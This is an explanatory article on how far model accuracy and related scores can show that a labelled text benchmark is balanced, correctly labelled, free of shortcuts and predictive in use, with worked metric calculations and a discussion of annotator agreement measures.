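# What model accuracy can and cannot show about whether a text benchmark is balanced and fit for use

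## What builders conclude from a good score

A labelled text dataset is a collection of texts that each have a label, such as positive or negative for a film review, or real or fake for a news story. It becomes a benchmark when people add a scoring rule and use it to compare models or to estimate how well a model does the task. Builders normally divide the texts into a training portion and a test portion. A program called a classifier uses the training portion to find which features of a text go with which label, then labels the test texts without having seen their answers. Its accuracy is the share of test texts on which its label matches the dataset's. This can differ from the share it labels correctly, because some of the dataset's labels may be wrong.

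Neuman and Cohen (2023) give a toy example in *A Dataset of 10,000 Situations for Research in Computational Social Sciences*. A set of 100 film plots is half romantic comedies and half horror, and a classifier is trained on 80 of them and tested on the other 20. It correctly labels nine of the ten romantic comedies and eight of the ten horror films, so its accuracy is 17 out of 20, or 85%. Recall is the share of romantic comedies that it identifies (nine of ten, 90%), and precision is the share of its "romantic comedy" labels that are correct (nine of eleven, 82%). Many papers combine the two into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 86% here.

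Whether 85% is good depends on the baseline, the score that some simple method reaches without doing the task. Half the plots are romantic comedies, so a program that gives that label every time gets 50%. Suppose all the horror plots came from one website, which prints the running time at the end of each summary. A classifier that looked for a running time would score 100% without using any information about genre. A feature that predicts the label in the dataset but is not what the builder wanted to test is called a shortcut.

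### Models as a check on the data

Scientific Data's *Data Descriptor Template* requires a technical validation section in which authors justify the reliability of their data; Scientific Data (2019) already had the same rule. The template suggests laboratory practices such as negative controls, analyses of experimental error and blinding. It doesn't mention training a model, and it advises against "exploratory computational analyses" in that section. Some authors report model results anyway. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers* (Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot, 2024) examined 4,041 papers that two data journals published between 2015 and mid-2023. It found that 8.81% reported machine-learning results on the data, with the share rising over the years. In the datasets track of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, the share was 93.53%. These counts cover all kinds of data, not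 only text, and don't separate authors who merely publish a score from those who offer it as proof of the data's quality.

Publishing a score for others to beat is a modest use and hard to object to, since it doesn't depend on the labels being right. *MASH* (2025), a dataset of social media posts about hurricanes, reports results for four standard text models. For most categories, accuracy is above 0.8 and macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes with equal weight, is above 0.75. *MASH* attributes the weaker macro F1 on some categories to the small number of examples.

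The modest use and the ambitious one can appear in the same paper. In *A gold-standard French-language annotated corpus of oncological entities with ICD-O normalisation* (2026), Pignat, Vucetic and colleagues present 1,301 synthetic cancer cases in which annotators marked every mention of a tumour type, body site or tumour grade. They trained five language models to find the same mentions, and four of the five reached a weighted F1 of about 89%. They say they wanted first benchmark scores for later studies to compare against. But they open their validation section by listing the experiment among the procedures that together confirm "the internal quality of the annotations and the usability of the dataset".

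Shakeri Hossein Abad, Butler and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Activity, Sedentary Behavior, and Sleep on Twitter*, are less definite about what their classifiers show. Their dataset, LPHEADA, holds 122,135 tweets from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each has three labels from paid crowd workers, who judged whether the tweet reported the writer's own recent exercise, sitting or sleep. The team ran four validation studies: a statistical analysis of the labels, a comparison of meaning across the four countries, a comparison of linguistic features, and 12 binary classifiers, one for each topic in each country. They say the four studies serve to verify the labels and set a baseline, but they do not say which of these purposes the classifiers serve.

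### Reliable labels, inferred from a classifier

*Classifying publications from the clinical and translational science award program* (Surkis, Hogle and colleagues, 2016) is the best example of the ambitious conclusion spelled out as an argument. The team wanted to sort articles from a large US funding programme by how far the research had moved from the laboratory towards public health, on a scale from T0 (basic science) to T4 (effects on whole populations). Coders from five universities first worked from written definitions, and on three pilot sets they all agreed on between 0 and 14% of the articles. A checklist of 34 questions raised that to 31%.

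To build its training set, the team then had coders at two institutions read each of 386 articles. The two institutions gave the same code to 64% of the articles and disagreed on 139. The lead author, who could see both earlier codes and the reasons for them, acted as an extra coder and settled 103 of the disagreements. The team dropped any article where her code matched neither institution's. It trained four learning algorithms on the remaining 349 articles, using the words in each title, abstract and set of subject headings but ignoring their order. There was one classifier for basic science, one for T1 and T2 together, and one for T3 and T4 together.

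The best areas under the curve (AUCs) were 0.94, 0.84 and 0.92. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random article from the class above a random article from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because its classifiers performed well, the team concluded that its labelling was reliable. They wrote, "Poor rater reliability in labeling would result in poor performing classifiers."

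The argument is valid, but its premise is only partly true. If the coders had assigned codes at random, no algorithm could have reached an AUC of 0.94 on articles it had not seen. But the team had already measured reliability directly and found it to be 64%. The classifiers could still do well because the coders' disagreements had been resolved or removed before training and testing. Roughly three in ten of the labels were the lead author's rulings, which would tend to be more uniform than the judgments of a mixed group of coders, and the articles that even she could not code had been dropped. A high AUC therefore shows that the final labels closely follow the vocabulary of the abstracts, not that two competent people reading the same article separately would label it alike.

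Dropping disputed texts remains common. *Exa-PSD* (2026), a sentiment dataset of 12,000 Persian tweets, keeps only the tweets that three taggers put in the same class. This is a reasonable way to get clean training data, but it also makes the test easier than classifying the original stream of tweets, which by itself raises the classifier's score.

Classifiers can also score well when annotators disagree about the labels. In *Investigating annotator bias in comment quality and incivility classification by formal education* (Wilms, Stoll and Ziegele, 2026), crowd workers judged whether 13,677 German online comments were of high quality. Agreement was poor, between 0.29 and 0.39 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect, yet classifiers trained on the majority votes reached macro F1 scores above 0.9. The researchers warn that their testing procedure may have inflated those scores, and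 it probably did, but an inflated score would still have misled anyone who took it as evidence that the annotators agreed.

### Four claims in one number

A builder who reports a good score and calls the dataset validated usually means that the classes are balanced, the labels are right, success requires the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure, and the score predicts results in use. These claims are independent. For example, a dataset with evenly split classes can have nonsensical labels, and one with perfect labels can still contain an obvious shortcut that lets a model succeed without the intended skill.

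One principle sorts out which of them a score supports. A score is evidence for a claim only so far as that score is likelier when the claim is true than when it is false. In terms of odds,

odds after seeing the score = odds before × (probability of the score if the claim is true ÷ probability of the score if it is false).

Some made-up figures show how much the conclusion depends on the second probability. Suppose a dataset with sound labels has a 90% chance of yielding a good score, and someone starts out 50% confident that the labels are sound. If a dataset with bad labels would yield a good score only 10% of the time, the ratio is 9 and a good score raises that confidence to 90%. If a dataset with bad labels would yield one 80% of the time, the ratio is 1.125 and the same score raises confidence only to 53%. So for each claim, it helps to ask what score one would see if the claim were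 false.

A bad score can also have more than one explanation. As part of their validation, Shakeri Hossein Abad and colleagues trained classifiers to guess which country a tweet came from. Average precision was only 31 to 37%, which the team took as a sign that the four countries' tweets were alike in meaning and style. They may be, but the classifiers could also have done poorly because they were weak or because they had too few examples, which is possible given that 81% of the tweets are Canadian and only 3% are Australian.

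**The classes are balanced.** Imbalance tends to raise accuracy, so a high score is, if anything, weak evidence against balance. A program that always gives the same label is 90% accurate when 90% of the texts carry that label, but only 50% accurate when there are two equal classes. The Australian part of LPHEADA shows this effect. The last column below gives the F1 score of a program that answers "no" to every tweet, calculated from the published class counts with each class weighted by its size.

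| Australian tweets about | Share labelled "yes" | Classifier's AUC | Classifier's F1 | F1 of always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 38% | 63 | 60 | 47 |
| Physical activity | 33% | 64 | 64 | 54 |
| Sedentary behaviour | 14% | 57 | 80 | 80 |

The most imbalanced of the three sets has by far the highest F1 and the lowest AUC. Its published precision and recall, 74 and 86, are exactly what a program that always answers "no" would get. Anyone who ranked the sets by F1 would put first the one on which the classifier had learned almost nothing. AUC avoids this problem because it does not change with the proportions of the classes, but for the same reason it cannot show whether the classes are balanced, which can only be found by counting the labels.

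**The labels are right.** Whether a high score supports this conclusion depends on the kind of labeling error. If the errors are random and unrelated to the text, the classifier cannot predict them and loses accuracy on every wrong label in the test portion, so a very high score is real evidence that such errors are few. If the errors follow a pattern in the text, the classifier learns the pattern and is scored as correct when it repeats the mistake. The coders in the translational research study argued over whether every systematic review should count as T3, and decided to include only reviews that could lead to a practice guideline. If they had included every review, the phrase "systematic review" would have become a dependable signal for T3, and the classifier's score might well have been higher.

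*Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts, 2025) used GPT-4 to relabel an existing dataset of 2,530 texts sent to therapists. The texts already had human labels for cognitive distortions, which are habits of biased thinking such as expecting the worst, but two annotators had agreed on them only 33.7% of the time. GPT-4 labeled the texts five times, and the researchers kept the labels that came up in at least four runs. They then trained the same kind of model on each set of labels. In detecting whether a text contained any distortion, the model reached a weighted F1 of 0.838 with GPT-4's labels and 0.768 with the human ones. The researchers concluded that their results "support the use of LLMs as reliable annotators".

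Each model, however, was scored against the same kind of label it had learned from. GPT-4's labels were consistent from run to run, and consistent labels are easier to learn whether or not they are correct. Sharma and colleagues corrected the scores for chance because the two sets of labels had different class proportions, and a smaller gap remained (0.571 against 0.515). That correction cannot show which labels were right, so they also asked three psychology experts to judge 101 texts on which the two sets differed, without telling them which label was whose. The experts' choices split almost evenly between GPT-4 and the human annotators, and the experts barely agreed with one another. The paper openly reports this result as inconclusive. It should have weighed more than the F1 scores, because this was the only test in the paper that could have come out differently if GPT-4's labels were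 wrong.

**Success requires the intended skill.** This claim is false if a dataset contains a shortcut, because a model can then score high without the skill, often higher than it would by using the skill. Neuman and Cohen, for example, had GPT-3.5 write 10,000 short descriptions, 100 for each of 100 types of situation, such as "someone is trying to impress you". A model trained on these descriptions then rated other texts on all 100 types, and a second classifier used the ratings to separate stories of pride or gratitude from stories of embarrassment, shame or guilt. It was 90% accurate against a baseline of 52%, and Neuman and Cohen count this as evidence of the dataset's quality.

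They also searched for simple rules to tell pride from shame, and those rules reached 87% accuracy. Eight of the ten rules used only two of the 100 types of situation: those in which desires could be gratified and those that could arouse positive emotions. It seems that telling pride from shame takes little more than telling pleasant situations from unpleasant ones. The 90% score is decent evidence that the ratings can make that distinction, but it is almost no evidence about the quality of the other 98 types, which could have been badly written without anyone noticing from this score.

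Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on what the builder wanted. Surkis and colleagues point out that the words "randomized controlled trial" are common in T1 and T2 articles and rare elsewhere, and they take this as a sign that the class is coherent. The phrase is a good cue for sorting papers. But their coders had reached agreement only by giving up rules of thumb about study types and asking what the research was for, and a program that treats an abstract as an unordered collection of words is hardly doing that. The way the team gathered articles also helped the program. T1 and T2 articles were scarce, so the team found more with a list of search terms. They had designed the list to catch every T1 and T2 article already found, so every article in both classes contained a listed term. A classifier could therefore safely rule out both classes for any abstract without one. How much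 this added to the 0.84 is unknown.

**The score predicts results in use.** The test portion usually comes from the same pool as the training portion, with the same sources, period and annotator habits. The test score will therefore be just as high if this claim is false and the classifier fails on texts from elsewhere. Wilms and colleagues had three sets of labels for the same comments, from workers with low, medium and high levels of schooling. The classifiers that scored above 0.9 on labels from their own group did significantly worse on labels from the other two.

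The translational research team recognised one form of this problem. The five universities might have local specialities that the classifiers would mistake for general signs of a category. The team set this concern aside because the AUC values were high. But those values came from articles by the same five universities, so they would have been high whether or not the classifiers had made this mistake.

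Their next test was much better. They ran the classifiers over some 40,000 articles from 61 institutions, took the 100 highest-scoring articles for each of the three classes, and had coders label them without seeing the scores. The coders confirmed 99, 91 and 95 of them. The team intended universities to accept the top-scoring articles automatically and code the rest by hand. This is the right test for that use, and the classifiers passed it. The result does not carry over to a university that wants to skip the hand coding. The lead author also coded 50 articles from each tenth of the basic-science classifier's score range. In the top tenth, 46 of the 50 were basic science, but between 0.5 and 0.6, where the score still favoured basic science, only 22 were.

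## Counting the classes and choosing a score that respects them

To check balance, count the texts under each label, in the training portion and the test portion separately. Accuracy can't stand in for the count, because it depends on the class sizes and on two other quantities at once. Let p be the share of texts that belong to class 1. If there are N texts, class 1 supplies p × N × (recall on class 1) correct labels, and class 2 supplies (1 − p) × N × (recall on class 2). Adding the two and dividing by N gives

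accuracy = p × (recall on class 1) + (1 − p) × (recall on class 2).

Suppose class 1 is hateful posts, and a classifier finds 60% of them and correctly passes 98% of the other posts. If one post in ten is hateful, its accuracy is 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.98, or 94.2%. On an even split, its accuracy would be 79%. The class split can't be inferred from accuracy alone, because a classifier with 94.2% recall on both classes has 94.2% accuracy at any split.

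Someone who also knows both recalls can solve for the balance:

p = (accuracy − recall on class 2) ÷ (recall on class 1 − recall on class 2).

Here that is −0.038 ÷ −0.38, or 10%. The calculation is circular for a builder, who already needs the class sizes to compute each recall. It helps somewhat when reading a paper that leaves out the counts, but rounding limits its precision. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, find that a reported accuracy of 0.83 with recalls of 0.95 and 0.80 fits any share from 13% to 27%. An accuracy of 0.90 with recalls of 0.91 and 0.90 fits every share from 0 to 100%.

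The equation is more useful for finding mistakes. Accuracy has to lie between the two recalls, so an accuracy of 0.95 with recalls of 0.90 and 0.92 is impossible on a single test set. Scores averaged over several train-test splits can deviate slightly from the equation even when nobody has made an error.

### How the scores move with the class shares

The usual two-class scores come from four counts. With "hateful" as the positive class, true positives (TP) are hateful posts that the classifier flags, and false negatives (FN) are hateful posts that it misses. False positives (FP) are harmless posts that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are harmless posts that it passes. The table shows each score for the classifier above as hateful posts become rarer, with its recalls fixed at 60% and 98%.

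| Score | How to compute it | 50% hateful | 10% hateful | 1% hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) ÷ all posts | 79.0% | 94.2% | 97.6% |
| Majority-class baseline | share of the most common label | 50.0% | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| Recall | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | average of the two recalls | 79.0% | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 96.8% | 76.9% | 23.3% |
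| F1 | 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN) | 74.1% | 67.4% | 33.5% |
| Macro-F1 | average of the two classes' F1 scores | 78.2% | 82.1% | 66.2% |
| Matthews correlation | (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.36 |

Accuracy rises as the flags become less reliable, and in the last column it is lower than the accuracy of never flagging anything. Only recall and balanced accuracy stay constant. The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between true and predicted labels, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Like macro-F1, it rises slightly and then drops, so it is unsafe for comparing datasets with different class shares.

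The most extreme example of the accuracy problem comes from an image collection, the iMet 2020 dataset. It has photographs of artworks from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, labelled with 3,474 possible attributes, such as a country or a material. The median image has four. *Cleaning and Structuring the Label Space of the iMet Collection 2020* (Nguyen and Kim, 2021) reports training a model that was 99.85% accurate over all the yes-or-no decisions about whether an image has an attribute. Answering "no" every time gets 99.86%. The model had learned something, since its F2 (a version of F1 that favours recall) was 65% when all the decisions were pooled. But F2 computed separately for each attribute averaged under 19%, and it was zero for 1,857 attributes.

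The F1 formula leaves out true negatives, so the score depends on which class the builder calls positive. In one example from Baygin and colleagues, the same predictions give an F1 of 0.73 with the rare class as positive and 0.98 with the common one. A program that flags everything also gets a high F1 on balanced data. Its recall is 1 and its precision is p, the share of positives, so its F1 is 2p ÷ (1 + p), which is 67% when the classes are even. An F1 of 70% on a balanced dataset is therefore barely better than flagging everything.

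With three or more classes, the averaging method matters as much as the score. Micro-F1 pools all decisions and equals accuracy when each text has one label. Weighted F1 averages the class scores by class size, and macro-F1 averages them equally. Baygin and colleagues compute all three for one set of predictions on classes of 800, 150 and 50 texts, and get 0.890, 0.888 and 0.707. Macro-F1 is lower mostly because of the smallest class, whose F1 is 0.44. Weighted F1 made the classifier look better than it was on LPHEADA's sedentary tweets.

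Two more scores use the classifier's ranking of the texts and need no cut-off. The AUC of the previous section is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate (the share of negative texts wrongly flagged) as the cut-off moves. Average precision is the mean of the precision values calculated at each positive text in the ranked list. A random ranking gets an average precision close to the share of positives. Baygin and colleagues took 100 positive and 100 negative scores and repeated each negative 99 times, so that positives fell from 50% to 1%. AUC stayed at 0.866, while average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354.

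Whether a score should stay stable as the class shares change depends on its purpose. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) compared five trained models with random guessing in a simulation that varied the class shares. The F scores changed so much with the shares that they barely separated the five models, while the best two stood out on AUC, balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation. That is a good reason to use AUC to rank models. But *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) argues that the recalls on each class give only a partial view of performance because they don't change with the class shares. A moderator who has to read every flagged post cares about precision. A sensible report therefore gives the count and recall for each class and, if someone will act on the flags, precision at the share of positives expected in use.

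### Balanced overall, lopsided within

Even totals can hide uneven parts. The table describes an invented set of 1,000 news stories.

| Source | Real | Fake | Share held by the source's most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| News agency | 380 | 20 | 95% |
| Local paper | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Blog | 20 | 380 | 95% |
| All | 500 | 500 | 50% |

The majority-class baseline is 50%. A program that gives each story the most common label of its source gets 380 + 100 + 380 right, or 86%, without using the story's content. Near-even class totals, like those of the widely used ISOT fake news dataset, don't rule out this kind of imbalance, so a builder should also count the classes within every source, topic, period and length band, and compute this second baseline.

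Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, studied a 2018 collection of news articles whose reliability labels belong to whole websites, so every article from a site has the same label. They sampled equal numbers of articles with each label, but about 69% of the sites shared one label, so the average site with the other label supplied more than twice as many articles as the average site in the majority. A language model reached 96.94% accuracy from the titles and text. They then shuffled the labels at random among the sites, so the model could learn only which site an article came from, and it still reached 95.04%.

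Single words can be unbalanced in the same way. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of comments were toxic, as in the paper's test set, nearly six in ten comments with the word were toxic. The paper's early classifiers gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. Toxic comments also tended to be shorter. Length can vary with the label even in a dataset designed with matched texts. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes families of replies written at five levels from cold to warm. The warmest reply was longer than the coldest in 79.5% of the families, by 7.7 words on average.

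Very fine bands exaggerate the problem. If someone assigned labels by coin toss and then cut the texts into bands of ten, picking the most common label in each band would still be right 62% of the time. Finding each band's most common label in the training portion and scoring that rule on the test portion avoids this.

### How many texts a class needs

A class can also be too small to measure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to put a range around a proportion. If k of n texts are correct, its 95% limits are

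(k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)) ÷ (n + 3.84).

For 38 correct out of 40, or 95%, the range is 83.5% to 98.6%. For 3,800 out of 4,000 it is 94.3% to 95.6%.

When the score is a recall, n is the size of the class, not of the whole test set. Okasa, de León and colleagues (2024), in *A Supervised Machine Learning Approach for Assessing Grant Peer Review Reports*, classified sentences from reviews of Swiss grant proposals. Their rarest category, sentences that describe the applicant with numbers such as publication counts, made up 1.6% of the data, or about eight of the 500 test sentences. Two of their models got macro-F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.94 on this category and a third got 0.83, although all three averaged 0.85 over the twelve categories. Finding six of the eight sentences with no false positives gives 0.93, and finding four gives 0.83, so two sentences could account for the whole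 gap. The Wilson range for a recall of six out of eight is 41% to 93%. Okasa and colleagues rightly also reported averages over five different splits.

These ranges assume independent texts, but articles from one publisher or posts by one person are not independent. Baygin and colleagues give an example with 700 measurements from ten people, where the simple range is 83% to 88% and the range that accounts for the grouping is 68% to 92%. In a text dataset, the equivalent is to resample whole publishers or authors.

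They calculate that estimating a proportion of about 95% to within two points takes 480 texts. If a class makes up 2% of what people write, finding 480 examples by random sampling means labelling about 24,000 texts. Most builders can't afford that, so they rebalance the classes.

### Ways of rebalancing, and the cues they add

**Undersampling** means discarding texts from the larger class. Every text left is real, but the discarding can turn a useless cue into a useful one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are hateful, and one forum supplied 50 of the hateful posts and 50 of the harmless ones. Always answering "harmless" is 90% accurate, and knowing which posts came from the forum doesn't improve on that. Keeping a random 100 of the 900 harmless posts leaves about six from the forum, along with its 50 hateful ones. A program that flags only the forum's posts is then about 72% accurate, against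 a baseline of 50%. Sampling within each source avoids this, in this case by keeping 50 harmless posts from the forum and 50 from elsewhere.

Keyword enrichment raises the share of the rare class by collecting texts that contain likely words. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) reports that fewer than 3% of tweets are hateful, so many builders label only tweets that match a list of hate words, which leaves out hate speech phrased in any other way. The list can also distort the mix of classes. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) compared three datasets and found that the more a dataset relied on keywords, the smaller its abusive class was relative to its merely offensive one. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) reports that scores on popular datasets were much lower in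 realistic settings with less of this sampling bias.

Searching by topic or user has similar dangers. In one dataset that Rahman and colleagues cite, 31% of the tweets are hateful, but a single user wrote 96% of the racist ones. They instead drew a large random sample of tweets, scored it with models trained on five older datasets, and had people label a random selection of the tweets that any model scored above a threshold. About 14% of the labeled tweets were hateful. This method is better than a word list, but it still misses hateful tweets that every model scored low.

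Builders also top up small classes from another source. Doneva, de Viragh and colleagues (2025), in *StudyTypeTeller*, labelled about 2,000 random neuroscience abstracts by type of study, then added 50 abstracts from their own earlier systematic reviews to each of the smaller classes. The smallest class ended up with 54 abstracts, all but about four of them from those reviews, so a model could use any quirk of the reviews' subject matter to recognise the class. Any such cue can't have been very strong, because the best model found only 45% of the class, probably five abstracts out of 11, with an uncertainty range of 21% to 72%.

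Dixon and colleagues used outside text more carefully. For each overrepresented identity word, they added harmless examples from Wikipedia articles, enough to bring the toxic share of examples containing that word into line with the whole dataset in each length band. Encyclopaedic style makes such examples easy to recognise as harmless, but they added them only to the training data and left their main test set unchanged. AUC on that test set barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959, and on artificial sentences built around identity words it rose from 0.952 to 0.960.

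**Synthetic examples** are now the easiest to get, since a language model can write as many as needed. If only the small class gets them, though, signs of machine writing become a cue for that class. Timoneda (2025), in *The Synthetic Imputation Approach*, warns that generated texts are often too similar to the examples in the prompt, which leads to overfitting, and recommends drawing a new set of five examples for each generated text. Inoshita (2026), in *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity*, compared ways of expanding training data on seven text datasets. No method that used a language model did significantly better than one that reuses real texts from the same class, and the gap grew with the imbalance. Longer generated texts were associated with lower accuracy. The generators were small models with about eight billion parameters, so a stronger one might narrow the gap.

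Removing one imbalance can also create another. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) started from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs split equally by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). To stop particular words from predicting the label, the researchers generated an altered version of each pair with a different label. This worked, but none of the new pairs was neutral, so the neutral class shrank to a sixth of the combined set and the majority-class baseline rose from 33% to about 42%.

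### From an even test set to an uneven stream

Suppose a builder has avoided all these traps and has a clean test set, half positive and half negative. A classifier has a recall of 95% on it and a false positive rate of 5%. For every 100 texts of each class it flags 95 positives and 5 negatives, so its precision is 95%. Then someone runs it on a stream in which 2% of texts are positive. Out of 10,000 texts, 200 are positive and it finds 190. It also flags 5% of the 9,800 negatives, which is 490. Only 190 of the 680 flagged texts are positive, a precision of 28%. In general,

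precision = (p × recall) ÷ (p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate),

where p is now the share of positives in the stream. To get back to 95% precision, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%, a fiftieth of what it has.

Such low shares are normal in content moderation. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) cites estimates that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the kind of abuse. *Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (2020) reviewed 63 datasets and judged nearly all of them "radically unrepresentative", with a far higher share of positives than a classifier's real input would contain.

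For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average, 0.7% were hateful. The hate speech classifiers they tested had an average precision of 87.2% on purpose-written test cases, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on these tweets. Part of that drop occurs because average precision falls with the share of positives, even if the classifier is just as good. But the negatives were also harder to distinguish from hate speech. Among the 50 tweets in each sample that the best model scored as most hateful, 32% on average were offensive without being hateful, and offensive tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones.

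A builder can keep an enriched test set and still estimate precision by measuring recall on the enriched positives and the false positive rate on a random sample of the stream. The sample has to be random because negatives that matched a keyword list are not typical negatives. The formula then gives the precision for any p. The random sample needs to be large. If a classifier flags none of 500 random negatives, the upper Wilson limit on its false positive rate is still 0.76%. At that rate, with 95% recall and 2% positives, precision would be 72%.

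## Comparing the score with agreement between annotators

The scores in the last section all measure how often a model matches the dataset's labels, so they mean little if the labels are poor. Dataset builders usually defend their labels by having two or more people label the same texts independently and reporting how often they agree. Many then compare that figure with the model's accuracy, and some conclude that a model has solved the task once it matches the labels as often as people match each other.

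In *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2020) reviewed papers that trained classifiers on tweets. The papers varied widely in whether they reported who had labelled the tweets, whether several people had labelled the same ones, and how closely those people agreed.

### Measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of texts that two annotators label alike. Chance inflates it. Two people who each call 95% of texts harmless will agree on about 90% of them without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

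kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the two annotators would agree if each kept their own label proportions but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

Two annotators who agree on 92% of 1,000 posts can have a high or low kappa, depending on how many posts they mark as hateful. If each marks half the posts as hateful, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and kappa is 0.42 ÷ 0.5 = 0.84. If each marks 5% as hateful, chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, and kappa is 0.015 ÷ 0.095 = 0.16. In the second case, each annotator marks 50 posts as hateful but only 10 are the same posts, so 910 of their 920 agreements are on posts they both consider harmless. Scoring one annotator against the other gives an F1 of 20% on the hateful class.

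Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. For each text, it takes the share of annotator pairs that agree, then averages over all texts. Chance agreement is the sum of the squared overall label shares. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

Krippendorff's alpha allows for missing labels and any number of annotators. On an ordered scale, it can treat confusing negative with positive as a worse disagreement than confusing negative with neutral. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, treats alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two annotators with no missing labels. This is only approximately true because alpha pools the two annotators' label proportions, but the difference is small unless they use the labels at very different rates.

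The problem in the 5% example also appears in *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026), a study of Nordic and Baltic benchmarks. Three annotators per language judged whether each of 100 test questions needed knowledge of the local culture. The Danish questions came from official citizenship and residence exams, and the majority answer was yes for 97 of them. All three annotators agreed on 84% of the questions, yet Fleiss' kappa was only 0.25, with a 95% range of −0.05 to 0.51. These figures imply that about 92% of the individual ratings were "yes", so a pair of annotators would agree 86% of the time by chance, compared with the 89% observed. The Norwegian annotators were unanimous on only 65% of their questions but had a higher kappa.

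Thellmann and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, which calculates chance agreement differently. With two labels, the formula is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of one label, so chance agreement shrinks as the labels become more uneven. For the Danish questions, chance agreement is 14% and AC1 is 0.88. Both agreement statistics are correct. The annotators rarely disagreed, but only three of the 100 questions were of the rarer kind, too few to show whether the annotators could tell the two kinds apart. To find out, a builder would need several people to label a sample with more questions of the rarer kind.

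### Whether agreement caps performance

The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016) was that agreement between annotators limits how well a model can do. For the study, 83 native speakers labelled over 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages as negative, neutral or positive, and about 15% of the tweets were labelled twice. The researchers then trained classifiers on growing amounts of data and used alpha to measure both the classifiers' performance and the annotators' agreement. The Polish classifier levelled off at 0.536, just under the annotators' 0.571. The Slovenian classifier reached 0.459, against 0.485 for the annotators. The English classifier reached 0.516, against 0.613, but was still improving.

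In some of Mozetič and colleagues' own datasets, though, the classifier scored higher than the agreement between annotators. The Bulgarian classifier reached 0.378 against the annotators' 0.367, and a classifier for tweets about Dow Jones stocks slightly beat the annotators' 0.438. They set the Bulgarian case aside because they considered agreement below 0.4 a poor guide to a task's difficulty, and they noted that few of the stock tweets had been labelled twice. Neither point shows that agreement between annotators is an upper limit on a classifier's score.

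Simple arithmetic shows that there isn't one. Suppose a task has two classes, each text has a right answer, and annotators make mistakes independently of each other. If one labeller is right with probability a and another with probability b, they match when both are right or both are wrong:

match rate = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b).

| Comparison | Calculation | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators, each 90% accurate | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 | 82% |
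| A 95%-accurate model and one annotator | 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 | 86% |
| A perfect model and one annotator | 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 | 90% |
| A perfect model and the majority of three annotators | 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 | 97% |

The two annotators match each other least often because either one's mistakes can cause a mismatch. A model with fewer mistakes matches either of them more often, and voting removes many of the annotators' mistakes. Agreement between single annotators is therefore the wrong comparison for a model scored on majority labels. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) points out that agreement between annotators is observable but their accuracy is not. A benchmark builder can work back from 82% agreement to 90% accuracy only by assuming that the annotators' mistakes are independent.

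In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen looked for the origin of the belief that agreement between annotators limits how well a system can score. They and a professional search service found many papers that asserted this but none that cited a source for it. They also found 20 systems, in six papers, that scored higher than the agreement between annotators. Many of these comparisons used F1 for the system and a different statistic for the annotators, so the two scores are not always directly comparable.

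Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided this by using the same measure for the model's score and the annotators' agreement. In their simulation, two annotators label texts that differ only in one number, and the higher the number, the more likely each annotator is to answer "yes". Each labels half of 1,000 training texts, and both label the same 100 test texts. A simple model trained on the combined labels reached an average F1 of 0.67 against the annotators, while the annotators reached 0.58 against each other. Kappa was 0.35 between the model and the annotators, and 0.16 between the two annotators.

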